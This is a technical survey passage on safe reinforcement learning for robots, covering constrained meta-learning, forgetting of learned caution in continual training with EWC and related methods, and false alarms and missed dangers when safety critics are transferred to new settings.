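*A CMDP-within-Online Framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Ding and colleagues, 2024) studies tasks that arrive one at a time. In each task the agent runs CRPO, an algorithm that improves reward while the cost is within the limit and otherwise lowers the cost. After M steps the agent returns a policy. Khattar and colleagues subtract the limit from that policy's expected cost and average the result over T tasks. With a limit of 10, a cost of 4 in one task can therefore cancel out a cost of 16 in another. This average also leaves out the policies the agent tried before the final one.

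Within one task, the final policy's excess cost is at most, apart from constants,

KL(π\* ‖ π₀)/(αM) + α

where α is the learning rate and the KL term measures how far the best policy π\* is from the starting policy π₀. A start close to the best policy therefore keeps the excess small. The method chooses a start that is close to the best policies of earlier tasks. If the agent learned those policies exactly, the average excess would be at most, again apart from constants,

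(1/√M) · √(log T/T + D²)

D² is the average KL distance from the most central starting policy to the tasks' best policies, so it is zero when all the tasks are identical. If D² is 0.04, going from 10 tasks to 1,000 lowers the second square root from about 0.52 to 0.22, but no number of tasks can bring it below 0.2. After that, only longer adaptation lowers the bound, and halving it takes four times as many steps. In practice the agent has only approximate policies from earlier tasks, which adds an error term. Extra tasks also help less, because the term that depends on the number of tasks T shrinks as 1/√T instead of log T/T.

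Khattar and colleagues tested the method on an icy grid with holes, a two-link pendulum, and simulated cheetah and humanoid robots. When the tasks differed a lot, the method generally reached high reward and met the limits sooner than agents that started from an old policy or an average of old policies. When the tasks were similar, a policy copied from one earlier task did about as well on the grid and the pendulum. Averaging old policies worked badly even for similar cheetah tasks, possibly because the policies interfered with each other. Khattar and colleagues leave learning without violations to future work.

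### Safety of the adapted policy

*Constrained Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Safety Guarantee with Differentiable Convex Programming* (Cho and Sun, 2023) adds a constraint to both levels of MAML. In a new task, the policy takes several steps of constrained policy optimisation (CPO). Each step looks for the small change that most increases predicted reward while keeping predicted cost within the limit. If no such change exists, the step only lowers the cost. The outer level then uses the results of these steps to improve the policy's starting point, subject to a limit on the average cost across the training tasks.

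To improve the starting point, the outer level must calculate how the starting point affects the result of each step. This is difficult because each step is the solution to an optimisation problem. Differentiable convex programming calculates this effect from the conditions that any solution must satisfy. Suppose a step chooses the number closest to 3 that is no larger than 2, which is 2. Moving the target from 3 to 3.1 changes nothing, but raising the limit to 2.1 moves the solution to 2.1. The derivative is therefore 0 with respect to the target and 1 with respect to the limit. The derivatives of a CPO step similarly show whether the cost limit is restricting the policy update.

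Ni and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, write that Cho and Sun's guarantee covers the adapted policy but not exploration in the new task. The practical version weakens this guarantee. The software could not handle many parameters, so Cho and Sun used policy networks with two layers of 32 and 16 units. They also limited each step by the distance between parameters, not by the change in the policy's behaviour. They acknowledge that this can compromise the guarantee of steady improvement, and they take several steps per task to reduce the problem.

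### Safety at every adaptation step

Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, aim for anytime safety. They train a starting policy, the meta-policy, that satisfies the constraint on every task in the training distribution. Each adaptation step then has an explicit solution, in which the probability of action a in state s is proportional to

exp(f(s, a) + [A_r(s, a) − u · A_c(s, a)]/η)

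Here f is the meta-policy's score for the action. The advantages A_r and A_c measure how much more reward or cost the action brings than the policy's average choice. The multiplier u sets the weight of cost, and η limits the size of the step.

Suppose the meta-policy gives two actions equal scores. The first has a reward advantage of 1 and a cost advantage of 2, and the second has −1 and −2. If η is 1 and u is 0, the new policy picks the first action 88 per cent of the time. This falls to 73 per cent when u is 0.25 and to 12 per cent when u is 1. Because the solution is explicit, the computer only has to search for u.

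Xu and Zhu prove that a small enough step from a safe policy produces another safe policy with at least as much reward. Strict safety weakens the reward guarantee when they compare their method with the best possible policy. The comparison involves a quantity B that depends on the distribution of tasks. If the limit on cost is 10 and B is 3, a strictly safe version comes close to the best policy for a limit of 7. A looser version comes close to the best policy for the real limit, but its cost may reach 13. B includes the factor 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 when γ is 0.99. Unless the other factors are tiny, the strict version's reward guarantee is weak and the looser version's cost may far exceed the limit.

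The proof also assumes that the agent knows the test task, as Ni and Kamgarpour point out. Each step uses the advantages of the new task, which an agent would normally have to estimate by acting in it. *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Mestres, Marzabal and Cortes, deals with such estimates for a single task. They prove that if the agent first collects enough episodes, an update to a safe policy produces another safe policy with a chosen probability.

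Xu and Zhu tested their method on six simulated locomotion and collision-avoidance tasks. They tracked the highest cost across test tasks, which checks a claim about every task better than an average would. *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning* reports that the method kept strictly within the limits, and that it was up to 70 per cent faster in training and up to 50 per cent faster in testing than existing methods. However, Li and colleagues could not get satisfactory performance within their own data budget from this method or from those of Cho and Sun and of Khattar and colleagues. They suggest that all three may need too many interactions.

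### Covering the task distribution

Ni and Kamgarpour assume only that the new task comes from the same distribution as the training tasks, and that training takes place in a simulator where violations do no harm. The agent need not know the new task. They write the constraint so that a policy is safe when its expected discounted total is zero or more, and any amount above zero is the policy's safety margin.

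Training has three parts:

1. **Cover the distribution.** The algorithm samples many tasks and keeps a smaller set, chosen so that nearly every sampled task is within a distance ε of one in the set. Distance here means the largest difference in reward, constraint, starting state or dynamics. If the estimate of how much the set covers is too uncertain, the algorithm doubles the sample and repeats the process.
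2. **Learn a candidate for each task in the set.** Each candidate is nearly the best policy for its own task. The algorithm records the reward and margin it expects from that candidate.
3. **Learn one safe policy for the whole set.** This policy must have a margin of at least ξ on every task. One way to find it, which Xu and Zhu use, is to improve the policy at each step on the task where it currently does worst.

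A new task is then very likely to be close to one in the set, so one of the candidates should be nearly the best policy for it. The agent does not know which candidate this is, and trying them in turn could be dangerous because a candidate that is safe in its own task may be unsafe in the new one.

### Mixing the safe policy with a candidate

The agent picks the candidate with the highest predicted reward and mixes it with the safe policy. Before each episode it chooses the candidate with probability α and the safe policy otherwise, then follows that policy until the episode ends. Suppose the safe policy has a margin of 0.2 and the candidate would violate the constraint by 0.3. The margin of the mixture is

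0.2 × (1 − α) − 0.3 × α = 0.2 − 0.5α

The mixture is safe as long as α is at most 0.4. When α is 0.4, two episodes in five follow a policy that is unsafe on its own, but the other episodes are far enough below the safety limit on average to keep the overall average within it. This approach suits a limit on average wear or fuel use much better than a ban on collisions.

The agent doesn't know the 0.3 in advance, so it starts by assuming the worst case. If each step's constraint value lies between −1 and 1 and γ is 0.9, the candidate's total could be as low as −10. The first weight is then about 1 per cent, ignoring small error terms. The agent runs the mixture for many episodes and compares the average reward and margin with their predicted values. If either is too far off, it discards the candidate and starts again with the next. Otherwise it raises the weight, multiplying the odds of using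 the candidate by about 1.5 each time.

Suppose the candidate has a predicted margin of 0 but a true one of −0.3, and its weight has reached 25 per cent. The mixture's predicted margin is 0.15 and its true margin is 0.075. The test may miss this error of 0.075, because it reliably detects only errors larger than half the predicted margin. At the next weight, one third, the predicted margin is 0.133 and the true margin is still positive at 0.033. The error is now 0.1, more than half the predicted margin, so the agent discards the candidate before its weight reaches 40 per cent.

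This caution takes many episodes. For a run of up to 10 million episodes and a 5 per cent error setting, the formula requires about 1.6 million episodes before the first increase if the margin is 0.2, and about 16,000 if the margin is 2.

### How much data adaptation needs

Ni and Kamgarpour prove that, with high probability, every mixture the agent tries is safe. To reach a policy within about ε of the best, the agent needs a number of samples that grows as

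C / (ξ² ε² (1 − γ)⁵)

apart from logarithmic factors. ξ is again the safe policy's margin, and C is the number of tasks needed to cover most of the distribution. Halving the margin at least quadruples the data. The best comparable method without a training phase replaces C with |S|²|A|/(1 − γ), where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. For 49 states, four actions and γ = 0.9, that is about 96,000.

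Training in advance therefore helps when C is small, as it is when most tasks are nearly alike. If tasks vary evenly in one property and each covering task accounts for a tenth of that property's range, ten covering tasks are enough. With six such properties, a million are needed. The theorem requires a much finer covering, with a covering distance on the order of 0.00002 for a margin of 0.2, an error of 0.1 and γ = 0.9.

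They also prove a matching lower bound. For some task distributions, any algorithm needs this much data to find a safe and nearly optimal policy, even if it can query any state of the new task. The bound applies even to algorithms that are allowed to be unsafe while they learn. Their method stays safe throughout learning and needs about the same amount of data, so once the agent has a safe policy to start from, staying safe adds little to the data needed in the worst case.

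Ni and Kamgarpour tested the method on a 7-by-7 grid. The tasks differed only in their noise level, which is how often the agent moved at random. With little noise, the best policy took a short route between forbidden areas, and with more noise it went round the edge. Most noise levels were close to 0.3, and none exceeded 0.5. On ten test tasks, their method lost about half as much reward while learning as the best of three alternatives, one of which was Xu and Zhu's. All four methods started from the same safe policy and stayed safe.

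In this test, a policy could count as safe even if it sometimes entered forbidden cells. Each entry had a cost of 10, and the limit on the discounted total was 1.5. An entry at step 10 counts as 10 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 3.5, so a policy could enter once at that step in 43 per cent of episodes and still meet the limit.

### Whether one policy can be safe on every task

The method requires one policy with a positive margin on every possible task. Such a policy was easy to find in the gridworld. A policy that is safe with the most noise is also safe with less, so Ni and Kamgarpour used the best policy for a noise level of 0.5. Similarly, braking early enough for the car with weak brakes is also safe for the car with strong ones. A wheeled robot can often satisfy the assumption by standing still, but it then earns little reward until the weight on a candidate has grown.

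The assumption fails when safety in one task requires what another task forbids. In the earlier narrow-bend example, no policy based only on the car's position and speed is safe with both normal and reversed steering. The policies in Ni and Kamgarpour's method depend only on the current state, so they can use the result of an earlier steering test only if the designer includes that result in the state. Li and colleagues' belief-based method allows for such tests directly.

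A wider range of tasks can also shrink the margin without removing it. If the safe policy has a margin of 2 on most tasks but 0.2 on one rare task, the agent must plan for a margin of 0.2 on every task. By the formula above, this requires at least 100 times as much data as a margin of 2 would.

### Tasks outside the training distribution

None of these guarantees covers a task unlike those in training, and Ni and Kamgarpour leave such shifts to future work. Their proof does show how far a margin extends. If two tasks are a distance d apart, a policy's margin can differ between them by at most

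d × [1/(1 − γ) + 2γ/(1 − γ)²]

For γ = 0.9 the bracket is 190, so a margin of 0.2 guarantees safety only up to a distance of about 0.001. Changing the probability of some outcome by a tenth of a percentage point can be enough to reach that distance. This is a worst case, and the gridworld's safe policy remained safe over a much wider range because less noise always helped. But at a noise level of 0.7, even this policy is not guaranteed to be safe.

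The agent begins by running the safe policy and comparing the results with its predictions, so it might notice the difference, but by then it may already have broken the limit. If it then discards every candidate, the algorithm doesn't specify what to do next.

Experiments give some evidence that policies can adapt to tasks outside the training range. Cho and Sun trained a simulated robot with three to six buttons and three to six hazards, then tested it with six to ten of each. They also tested a car with more hazards than in training and a cost limit of 5 instead of 10. The car adapted to the tighter limit, while the competing methods were unstable or failed. But in the button task, the objects were spread over roughly twice the area, so the floor was no more crowded than in training. Each method had only three training runs.

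Moeini and colleagues tested SCARED, a policy that adapts without changing its parameters by taking the history of its actions, rewards and costs as input. Training applies the cost limit to the expected cost of each episode separately. If two episodes cost 4 and 16 and the limit is 10, training penalises the second episode's excess of 6, which the first episode would offset under Khattar and colleagues' average. In tasks with goals and obstacles in new positions, SCARED did better than the competing methods, including Xu and Zhu's. Its costs were highest at the start, when the agent knew least about the task, and fell as the history grew.

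## Keeping constraints through a sequence of tasks

Most of the methods in the previous section begin each new task from the same trained starting point. A robot in long-term use instead keeps training one network as its tasks change. It may return to an old task months later and still need the safe behavior it first learned there.

### How new training erases old caution

Suppose a delivery robot has learned to slow down near stairs and then spends a month on a floor without any. The same network parameters control its speed everywhere. Training on the new floor rewards faster driving, and the new data contain no stairs, so nothing counteracts parameter changes that also make the robot drive faster near stairs. The robot can lose the learned behavior without committing any violations on the new floor, and nobody will notice until it works near stairs again.

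Forgetting is the loss of performance or safety on earlier tasks after training on later ones. Suppose the cost limit is 10 in both of these tasks:

| | Expected cost in task A | Expected cost in task B |
|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 30 | 30 |
| After training on A | 8 | 22 |
| After further training on B | 17 | 9 |

After training on task B, the agent forgets part of its caution in task A, where the cost rises from 8 to 17 and exceeds the limit. This forgetting is negative backward transfer, where later training harms performance on an earlier task. Backward transfer would have been positive if training on B had lowered the cost in A from 8 to 6. Forward transfer is the effect of earlier training on a later task. It is positive here because training on A lowers the cost in B from 30 to 22 before the agent has trained on B.

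The same kind of table could be made for rewards, and it might show a different pattern. An agent's reward in task A can stay the same while its cost there doubles. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a review of robot learning, warns that preserving task performance does not necessarily preserve safety.

### Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, is a common way to reduce forgetting. After each task, the program saves the value θᵢ\* of every network parameter and estimates its importance Fᵢ. In the next task it minimises

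loss on the new task + (λ/2) · Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ\*)²

where λ sets how strongly the old task counts. Suppose two parameters, x and y, both ended the old task at 0, and the new task's loss is (x + y − 2)². Ordinary training would move both to 1. If x has an importance of 10, y has an importance of 0.1 and λ is 2, the minimum is at about x = 0.02 and y = 1.80. The new task gets nearly what it needs, almost entirely from the parameter that the old task hardly used.

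The importance of a parameter is the average, over recorded steps of the old task, of

(∂ log π(a | s) / ∂θᵢ)²

which measures how strongly the parameter affects the probability of the actions the agent took. This average may protect skill better than caution, because a careful agent seldom comes near a hazard. Suppose one recorded step in 1,000 is near a hazard. A parameter with a squared derivative of 50 on those steps and 0 elsewhere gets an importance of 0.05. One with a squared derivative of 1 on every step gets an importance of 1, and so 20 times the protection.

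EWC also has no cost term, so it preserves whatever the agent did before, safe or not. *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas, 2025) adds one by replacing the reward with r − βc, where c is the cost and β is a fixed weight. The resulting method, Safe EWC, uses a fixed penalty, which Ray and colleagues objected to.

### Robots that lose a leg and get it back

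Their 2025 study used two simulated robots, a cheetah and an ant, that had to travel as far as possible without exceeding a speed limit. Every million training steps, the robots lost their front or back legs or had them restored, so each condition occurred at least twice in eight million steps. The researchers chose changes this severe because a single policy could handle milder ones, such as a different mass or friction.

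They compared Safe EWC with CPO, the constrained algorithm that Cho and Sun later combined with MAML, and with EWC added to proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO is a standard algorithm that maximises reward without accounting for cost. They measured forgetting as the percentage drop in reward between the end of one visit to a condition and the start of the next. For example, an agent that earned 2,000 at the end of one visit and 1,500 at the start of the next forgot 25 per cent. Each cell below gives this percentage, followed by the total cost per visit.

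| Condition | CPO | PPO with EWC | Safe EWC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, intact | 46.6 / 787 | 26.1 / 25,044 | 19.6 / 680 |
| Cheetah, no back leg | 67.9 / 386 | 71.8 / 1,074 | 62.3 / 396 |
| Cheetah, no front leg | 108 / 630 | 30.8 / 707 | 36.2 / 17 |
| Ant, intact | 15.1 / 874 | −402.2 / 11,543 | −507.2 / 323 |
| Ant, no back legs | 50.8 / 914 | −7.0 / 2,551 | −16.7 / 218 |
| Ant, no front legs | 44.4 / 872 | 21.2 / 6,847 | 31.9 / 305 |

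CPO, the safe method, forgot more than PPO with EWC in five of the six conditions, although PPO with EWC had no safety term and broke the speed limit far more often. The negative figures mean that the ant performed better when it came back than when it left. Both EWC methods were slow to learn to control the ant, so they had little to forget and could still improve a lot.

These percentages measure lost reward, so they show that CPO lost skill but not whether it lost caution. Cost is also a poor measure of retained caution in these tasks, because a robot that has forgotten how to run cannot move fast enough to break a speed limit. Coursey and colleagues attribute some of the low costs on the damaged cheetah to its slow movement.

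The study also assumes that the constraint stays fixed. The cheetah has the same speed limit on one leg as on two, so remembering the limit is always right. The researchers note that in some systems the definition of safety may change with the task.

### Eight methods on three benchmarks

In April 2026, a larger study, *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026), compared eight methods on the cheetah, the ant and a robot arm, with five training runs each. Seven were the earlier three, plain PPO, PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, PPO with the steadier multiplier of Stooke and colleagues (PID), and experience replay, which mixes old recorded steps into each update. The eighth was Cost-Fisher EWC, a new variant that gives parameters less protection if they mattered during costly steps.

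The forgetting score is the reward an agent lost on a task divided by the reward it had gained through training. An agent that improved from 0 to 2,000 and earned 1,500 when it returned to the task scores 0.25. The table gives final reward, forgetting and total cost, averaged over all conditions.

| Method | Cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 / 0.242 / 7,368 | 3,282 / 0.022 / 9,181 |
| CPO | 1,536 / 0.588 / 496 | 2,709 / 0.303 / 886 |
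| PPO, Lagrangian | 1,554 / 0.284 / 831 | 2,676 / 0.001 / 1,010 |
| PPO, PID | 1,488 / 0.242 / 577 | 2,689 / 0.013 / 801 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 / 0.242 / 6,423 | 3,645 / 0.008 / 11,062 |
| Experience replay | 505 / 0.173 / 667 | Ran out of memory |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 / 0.180 / 393 | 2,690 / 0.051 / 312 |
| Cost-Fisher EWC | 2,067 / 0.221 / 6,294 | 3,740 / 0.006 / 11,209 |

Safe EWC had the lowest cost on both robots, although on the cheetah its lead over CPO was small compared with the variation between runs. It earned about a fifth less reward than plain PPO. Some of that loss is unavoidable, since PPO earned part of its reward by exceeding the speed limit. Safe EWC earned at least as much reward as most of the methods that stayed within the limit.

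Read with the table, the 2025 result doesn't show that safety terms in general cause forgetting. On the cheetah, plain PPO, PPO with EWC and the PID version all forgot exactly the same amount, even though the PID version has a safety term and no protection against forgetting. CPO is the exception, but it builds on a different algorithm from the rest and learned the ant faster, so it had more to forget.

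The study also does not show how much EWC contributes to Safe EWC's low cost. Adding EWC to PPO cut the cheetah's cost by only 13 per cent and raised the ant's by 20 per cent. Cost fell sharply when the reward also included a penalty for cost, but Coursey and colleagues did not test that penalty without EWC. When they put the cost into the training loss instead of the reward, the results matched those of PPO with EWC to the last digit. The researchers suggest that the cost term was too weak compared with the other terms. Another possible explanation is that the program added recorded costs to the loss as constants, which would leave its gradient unchanged.

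Cost-Fisher EWC divides each step's contribution to the importance estimate by one plus the step's cost, so that later training can overwrite unsafe habits more easily. The method barely affected safety. In the speed tasks, each step's cost is either 0 or 1, so the division can at most halve a contribution. But the method did no better in the arm tasks, where costs were much larger. Coursey and colleagues conclude that letting an agent forget unsafe behaviour is not enough to make it safe.

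### The arm and the coffee mug

In the third benchmark, Safe Continual World, a robot arm had to close a tap, push a button and close a drawer, and then do all three again. A coffee mug stood between the arm and its goal, and the cost at each step was the mug's tilt in degrees.

| Method | Success rate | Forgetting | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 89% | 0.440 | 112,210 |
| CPO | 85% | 0.560 | 68,818 |
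| PPO, Lagrangian | 12% | 0.025 | 55,758 |
| PPO, PID | 1% | −0.618 | 18,057 |
| PPO with EWC | 88% | 0.366 | 130,253 |
| Safe EWC | 14% | 0.070 | 25,014 |
| Cost-Fisher EWC | 79% | 0.510 | 126,259 |

Three of the four methods that penalised or limited cost hardly learned the tasks. Their low forgetting scores therefore mean little, because an agent that never learned to push the button cannot forget how to do it. The costs also varied widely between runs and tasks, and for plain PPO the standard deviation was more than twice the mean.

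The size of the penalty may explain much of Safe EWC's failure. Coursey and colleagues set β to 5, a value that the 2025 study had chosen to balance reward and cost in the speed tasks. In those tasks, the penalty subtracts at most 5 from the reward at each step. A mug lying flat has a cost of 90, so the same β subtracts 450 at every step until the arm sets the mug upright or the episode ends. The arm can avoid this penalty by staying away from the mug, but then it can't reach the button.

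CPO completed the tasks, and its cost curve is the most direct evidence in either study of an agent forgetting safe behavior. The mug tipped much more often when the task first changed from the tap to the button, but that spike shows only that the caution learned with the tap did not fully carry over to a new movement. The arm then learned the button task, moved on, and tipped the mug again when the button task returned, even though the mug and the rule about it had not changed. Safe EWC had no such spike, but it also seldom completed a task.

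### Separating the cost term from the memory term

Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, tested the two components separately, in simulation and on a physical robot arm. They trained a policy in a simulator with widely varied joint behaviour and sensor noise, then let it adapt to four reaching targets, one after another. The arm had to stop before its joints reached a safety limit. They used an algorithm like the CRPO in Khattar and colleagues' study rather than subtracting cost from reward. Unlike CRPO, it blends the reward and cost goals when the cost is near the limit.

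Without the cost term, the arm learned to speed up, overshoot the target and hit its joint limits, and adding EWC did not prevent this. With the cost term alone, it adapted quickly and safely to the current target but did worse on the other three. Only the version with both improved on the original policy's combined score for reward and cost across all four targets. However, EWC slowed the correction where the original policy was unsafe, and the cost term made the arm approach targets slowly or keep away from one close to a joint limit.

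This method applied EWC only to the policy, so the network that estimates cost could still learn freely from the physical robot. SQRL does the reverse, adapting the policy and freezing the safety critic. In a grasping task, adaptation raised the success rate on the physical robot from 20 to 60 per cent and eliminated the collisions, but the test covered only five runs and one object position. The method also assumes that later changes in the robot stay within the range of variation simulated, and it can't detect when they don't.

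### Replay, regularisation and frozen modules

Experience replay gives the designer the most control over what the agent remembers. The designer can have the agent rehearse rare near-misses, whereas EWC averages them with thousands of harmless steps. The 2026 experiment was a weak test of replay. Half the data in every update came from a store of five million old steps, but PPO is designed to learn from fresh data, and the cheetah made little progress. Five million of the ant's observations, at 105 numbers each, should take up only about 2 GB, so the memory failures on a computer with 256 GB may be due more to the implementation than to replay itself.

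EWC stores each parameter's old value and importance for every past task, so it needs no old recordings during later training. It penalizes changes to the old values, but a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty. *SafeAdapt* replaces the penalty with a hard boundary. Before the new task begins, it computes a box around the old parameters within which every policy is safe on the old task. If a parameter was 0.50 and the box allows a change of 0.03, a training step that would move it to 0.56 stops at 0.53.

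To certify the box, the program checks every state in which some action is unsafe. For each of these states, it computes a lower bound on the total probability of the safe actions that holds for every policy in the box. Suppose a state has three safe actions and one unsafe one. If the bound is above 75 per cent, at least one safe action must have a probability above 25 per cent, and the unsafe action must have one below 25 per cent. An agent that always takes its most probable action will then choose a safe one.

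In a small grid world where the agent had to avoid holes in the ice, all three forms of further training mastered a new layout of holes. They differed in what remained of the old one:

| Training on the new layout | Dangerous states handled safely | Safe episodes on the old layout |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 88% | 10% |
| EWC | 94% | 60% |
| Certified box | 100% | 100% |

With EWC, the agent kept its caution in 94 per cent of the states that required it, yet 40 per cent of its episodes ended in a hole. One forgotten state is enough to cause a fall if it lies on the agent's usual path. The certificate requires a finite list of states, a label for every unsafe action and a source policy that is already safe. It also doesn't guarantee that the box contains a good policy for the new task. On the largest grid, 8 by 8, performance on the new task fell slightly.

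A separate frozen module, such as SQRL's critic or the instinct network of Grbic and Risi, cannot forget because it is no longer trained. The policy can still change freely, and *SafeAdapt* points out that a safety filter can hide the policy's forgetting. The agent appears as safe as before while the filter corrects more and more of its actions, and the forgetting becomes visible only if the filter fails or is removed. Counting how often the filter intervenes on old tasks would reveal the forgetting earlier. A frozen module also cannot adjust when the robot's dynamics change.

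### Training on all the tasks at once

If data from every task is available from the start, the agent can train on all the tasks together. This avoids the forgetting caused by training on tasks one after another, because every task stays in the training data. The tasks can still interfere with one another, and a method has to keep the cost within the limit in each of them.

*CDCP* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained one model on recordings from nine simulated driving tasks that differed in road layout and traffic density. The model is a diffusion model, which refines random noise step by step into a sequence of driving actions. Its inputs include a written description of the task, a short example of expert driving, a target reward and the remaining cost budget. The cost limit was 25 in every task.

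Simpler extensions of single-task methods either earned too little reward to be useful or exceeded the cost limit. One had an average cost of 0.6 but a reward of −2.6. Another earned a reward of 178 at a cost of 39.8. A third kept its average cost within the limit, at 22.2, but exceeded the limit on the three easiest roads, with costs of 37.0, 33.2 and 30.8. CDCP earned 270 at an average cost of 23.1, and its highest cost in any task was 25.2. This result came partly from adjusting the weight of each task during training so that none dominated. Without that adjustment, reward fell and cost slightly exceeded the limit.

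Because the cost limit is an input, a user can tighten it without retraining. With a limit of 20 the average cost was 19.9, and with a limit of zero it was 1.3. Guan and colleagues also trained a model on six tasks with light and medium traffic and tested it in dense traffic on the same kinds of road. It stayed within the limit on two roads and close to it on the third. The model received examples of expert driving for these new tasks, so it did not adapt to the denser traffic unaided.

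Theory for training on several tasks at once under constraints is less developed. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) describes learning shared representations under constraints as underexplored even for bandits, a simpler kind of problem in which actions do not change the state.

### When the old constraint is wrong

The studies with legged robots treat any loss of an old constraint as a failure. The 2026 study uses a more general formal definition, in which each task has its own cost function and limit, and the policy must stay within each task's limit when performing that task, whether the task is past or present. For example, a driver should keep 40 m from the next car in the rain and perhaps 20 m on a dry road, so remembering both rules is useful only if the agent can tell which one applies.

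Sometimes an agent should drop an old rule entirely, for example after a mechanic permanently replaces a car's weak brakes. EWC cannot distinguish an obsolete rule from a valid one. In the two-parameter example, it would hold x near its old value even if that value had become dangerous. Stored data can also become outdated. A following distance that was safe with good brakes may still be labeled "safe" after they wear out. *Who Improves the Robot?* recommends rechecking old safety labels against the current dynamics and sensors.

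Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, keeps the general goal fixed, such as avoiding collisions, and recalculates the specific constraints as conditions change. In denser traffic, for instance, the required gap grows. The method, LILAC+, also divides the remaining cost budget B over the remaining N steps and permits at each step a cost of at most

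(B/N) / (1 + αR + β · max(0, ρ − 1))

R is the predicted risk, and α and β are fixed weights. The ratio ρ is how fast conditions are changing divided by how fast the agent has recently adapted. If B is 4 and N is 40, the basic allowance is 0.1. With αR at 0.5, β at 1 and ρ at 1.5, the allowance falls to 0.05.

In a simulated motorway merge with strong changes in traffic, an agent without constraints averaged 165.1 violations, with a reward of 177.6. Fixed constraints reduced these figures to 4.8 and 119.5, and LILAC+, which adapts its constraints, reduced them to 1.6 and 109.7. Adapting the constraints therefore removed two thirds of the remaining violations but lowered the reward by about 8 per cent. LILAC+ had fewer violations even though it kept less clearance on average than the agent with fixed constraints, which suggests that it was cautious at better moments.

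However, the program read the traffic conditions directly from the simulator, while a real car would have to infer them. Tomashevskiy claims safety only if detection and prediction are accurate. If the detector mistook a wet road for a dry one, an adaptive system could shorten a following distance that a fixed rule would have kept.

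## False alarms and missed dangers after transfer

A transferred constraint causes a false alarm when it forbids something safe and a missed danger when it permits something harmful. The example of the two braking cars showed how a difference in dynamics can cause both errors, but they can also occur when the dynamics stay the same and the agent remembers the constraint perfectly.

### Red tiles and hot tiles

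Suppose a robot learns to cross a factory floor where some tiles are hot enough to damage it. In training, every hot tile is red and every red tile is hot. The robot's safety critic learns to go by colour, gives red tiles a score of 0.9 and grey tiles 0.02, and makes no mistakes. The target floor has 100 tiles:

| | Hot | Cold |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 10 | 20 |
| Grey | 5 | 65 |

With a threshold of 0.1, the critic blocks all 30 red tiles. It therefore blocks 20 of the 85 safe tiles and misses 5 of the 15 dangerous ones. Changing the threshold cannot fix both errors, because all tiles of one colour have the same score:

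| Threshold | Tiles blocked | False alarms | Missed dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | None | 0 | 15 |
| Between 0.02 and 0.9 | Red | 20 | 5 |
| Below 0.02 | All | 85 | 0 |

If a missed danger is k times as bad as a false alarm, these settings have weighted error totals of 15k, 20 + 5k and 85. Blocking the red tiles is best only when k is between 2 and 13. If k is above 13, the robot should stay off the floor altogether. A better critic would need another input, such as a temperature sensor, and training data in which colour and heat do not always go together.

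### Where the errors come from

| Cause | On the factory floor | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading feature | The critic uses colour as a sign of heat | Both |
| Missing data | The training floor had no blue tiles | Either, depending on how the critic scores blue |
| Badly placed threshold | The scores rank the tiles correctly, but the cut-off is wrong | False alarms if it is too low, missed dangers if it is too high |
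| New hazard | Some tiles are slippery, but the failure label covers only heat | Missed dangers |

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When they then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went to the gem 89 per cent of the time, following colour instead of shape. In another game, the coin that agents were meant to collect always lay at the end of the level during training. The agents learned to run to the end, and often skipped the coin when it lay elsewhere. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced this error.

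Another remedy is to remove misleading inputs by giving the policy only those that causally affect the task, which requires the designer to know which ones those are. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes this approach. In one of its experiments, an agent that relied on a shortcut lost 96 to 97 per cent of its return when the shortcut stopped working. Both studies concern reward, but a safety critic's training is ambiguous in the same way when its labels fit two different rules.

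Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, explain how missing data can produce both errors. Some methods of constraint inference score a route by

exp(total reward) × φ₁ × φ₂ × … × φ_T

where φₜ is the learned probability that step t is safe. If a route has 20 slightly unfamiliar steps with a φ of 0.9 each, their product is only 0.12, so the method may reject a safe route. But a single step with a φ of 0.5, about which the method knows nothing, only halves the score. An extra reward of 0.7 makes up for that, so the method may favour a dangerous shortcut.

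Papadopoulos and Vouros tested several methods on four simulated robot tasks, with 40 human demonstrations per task. VICRL, an existing method that infers a probability distribution over constraints, made opposite errors in two of the tasks. In a button-pressing task, its average cost was 35, compared with 432 for an unconstrained agent with matching settings, but its reward was −14.1 instead of 11.7. The human demonstrators earned 14.1 with zero cost, so avoiding cost did not require giving up that much reward. In a goal-reaching task, VICRL's cost was 63, compared with 57 without a constraint, so the inferred constraint gave no visible protection.

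Their own method, SafeQIL, discourages the agent from expecting more reward in unfamiliar states than in comparable demonstrated ones. In the goal-reaching task, it had a lower cost than the unconstrained version of the algorithm (34 versus 49), but also a lower reward (5.3 versus 27.5). The agents were tested on the tasks that people had demonstrated, so these errors arose even without transfer.

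### Why standard scores hide the errors

The colour critic classifies 75 of the 100 target tiles correctly. A critic that never blocks anything would get 85 right, because most tiles are cold, so it would have higher accuracy despite missing every danger. Violation counts, in turn, leave out false alarms. With the colour critic, a robot that steps on permitted tiles at random lands on a hot one 7 per cent of the time (5 out of 70), compared with 15 per cent without it. The count includes this improvement but not the 20 safe tiles that the robot can no longer use.

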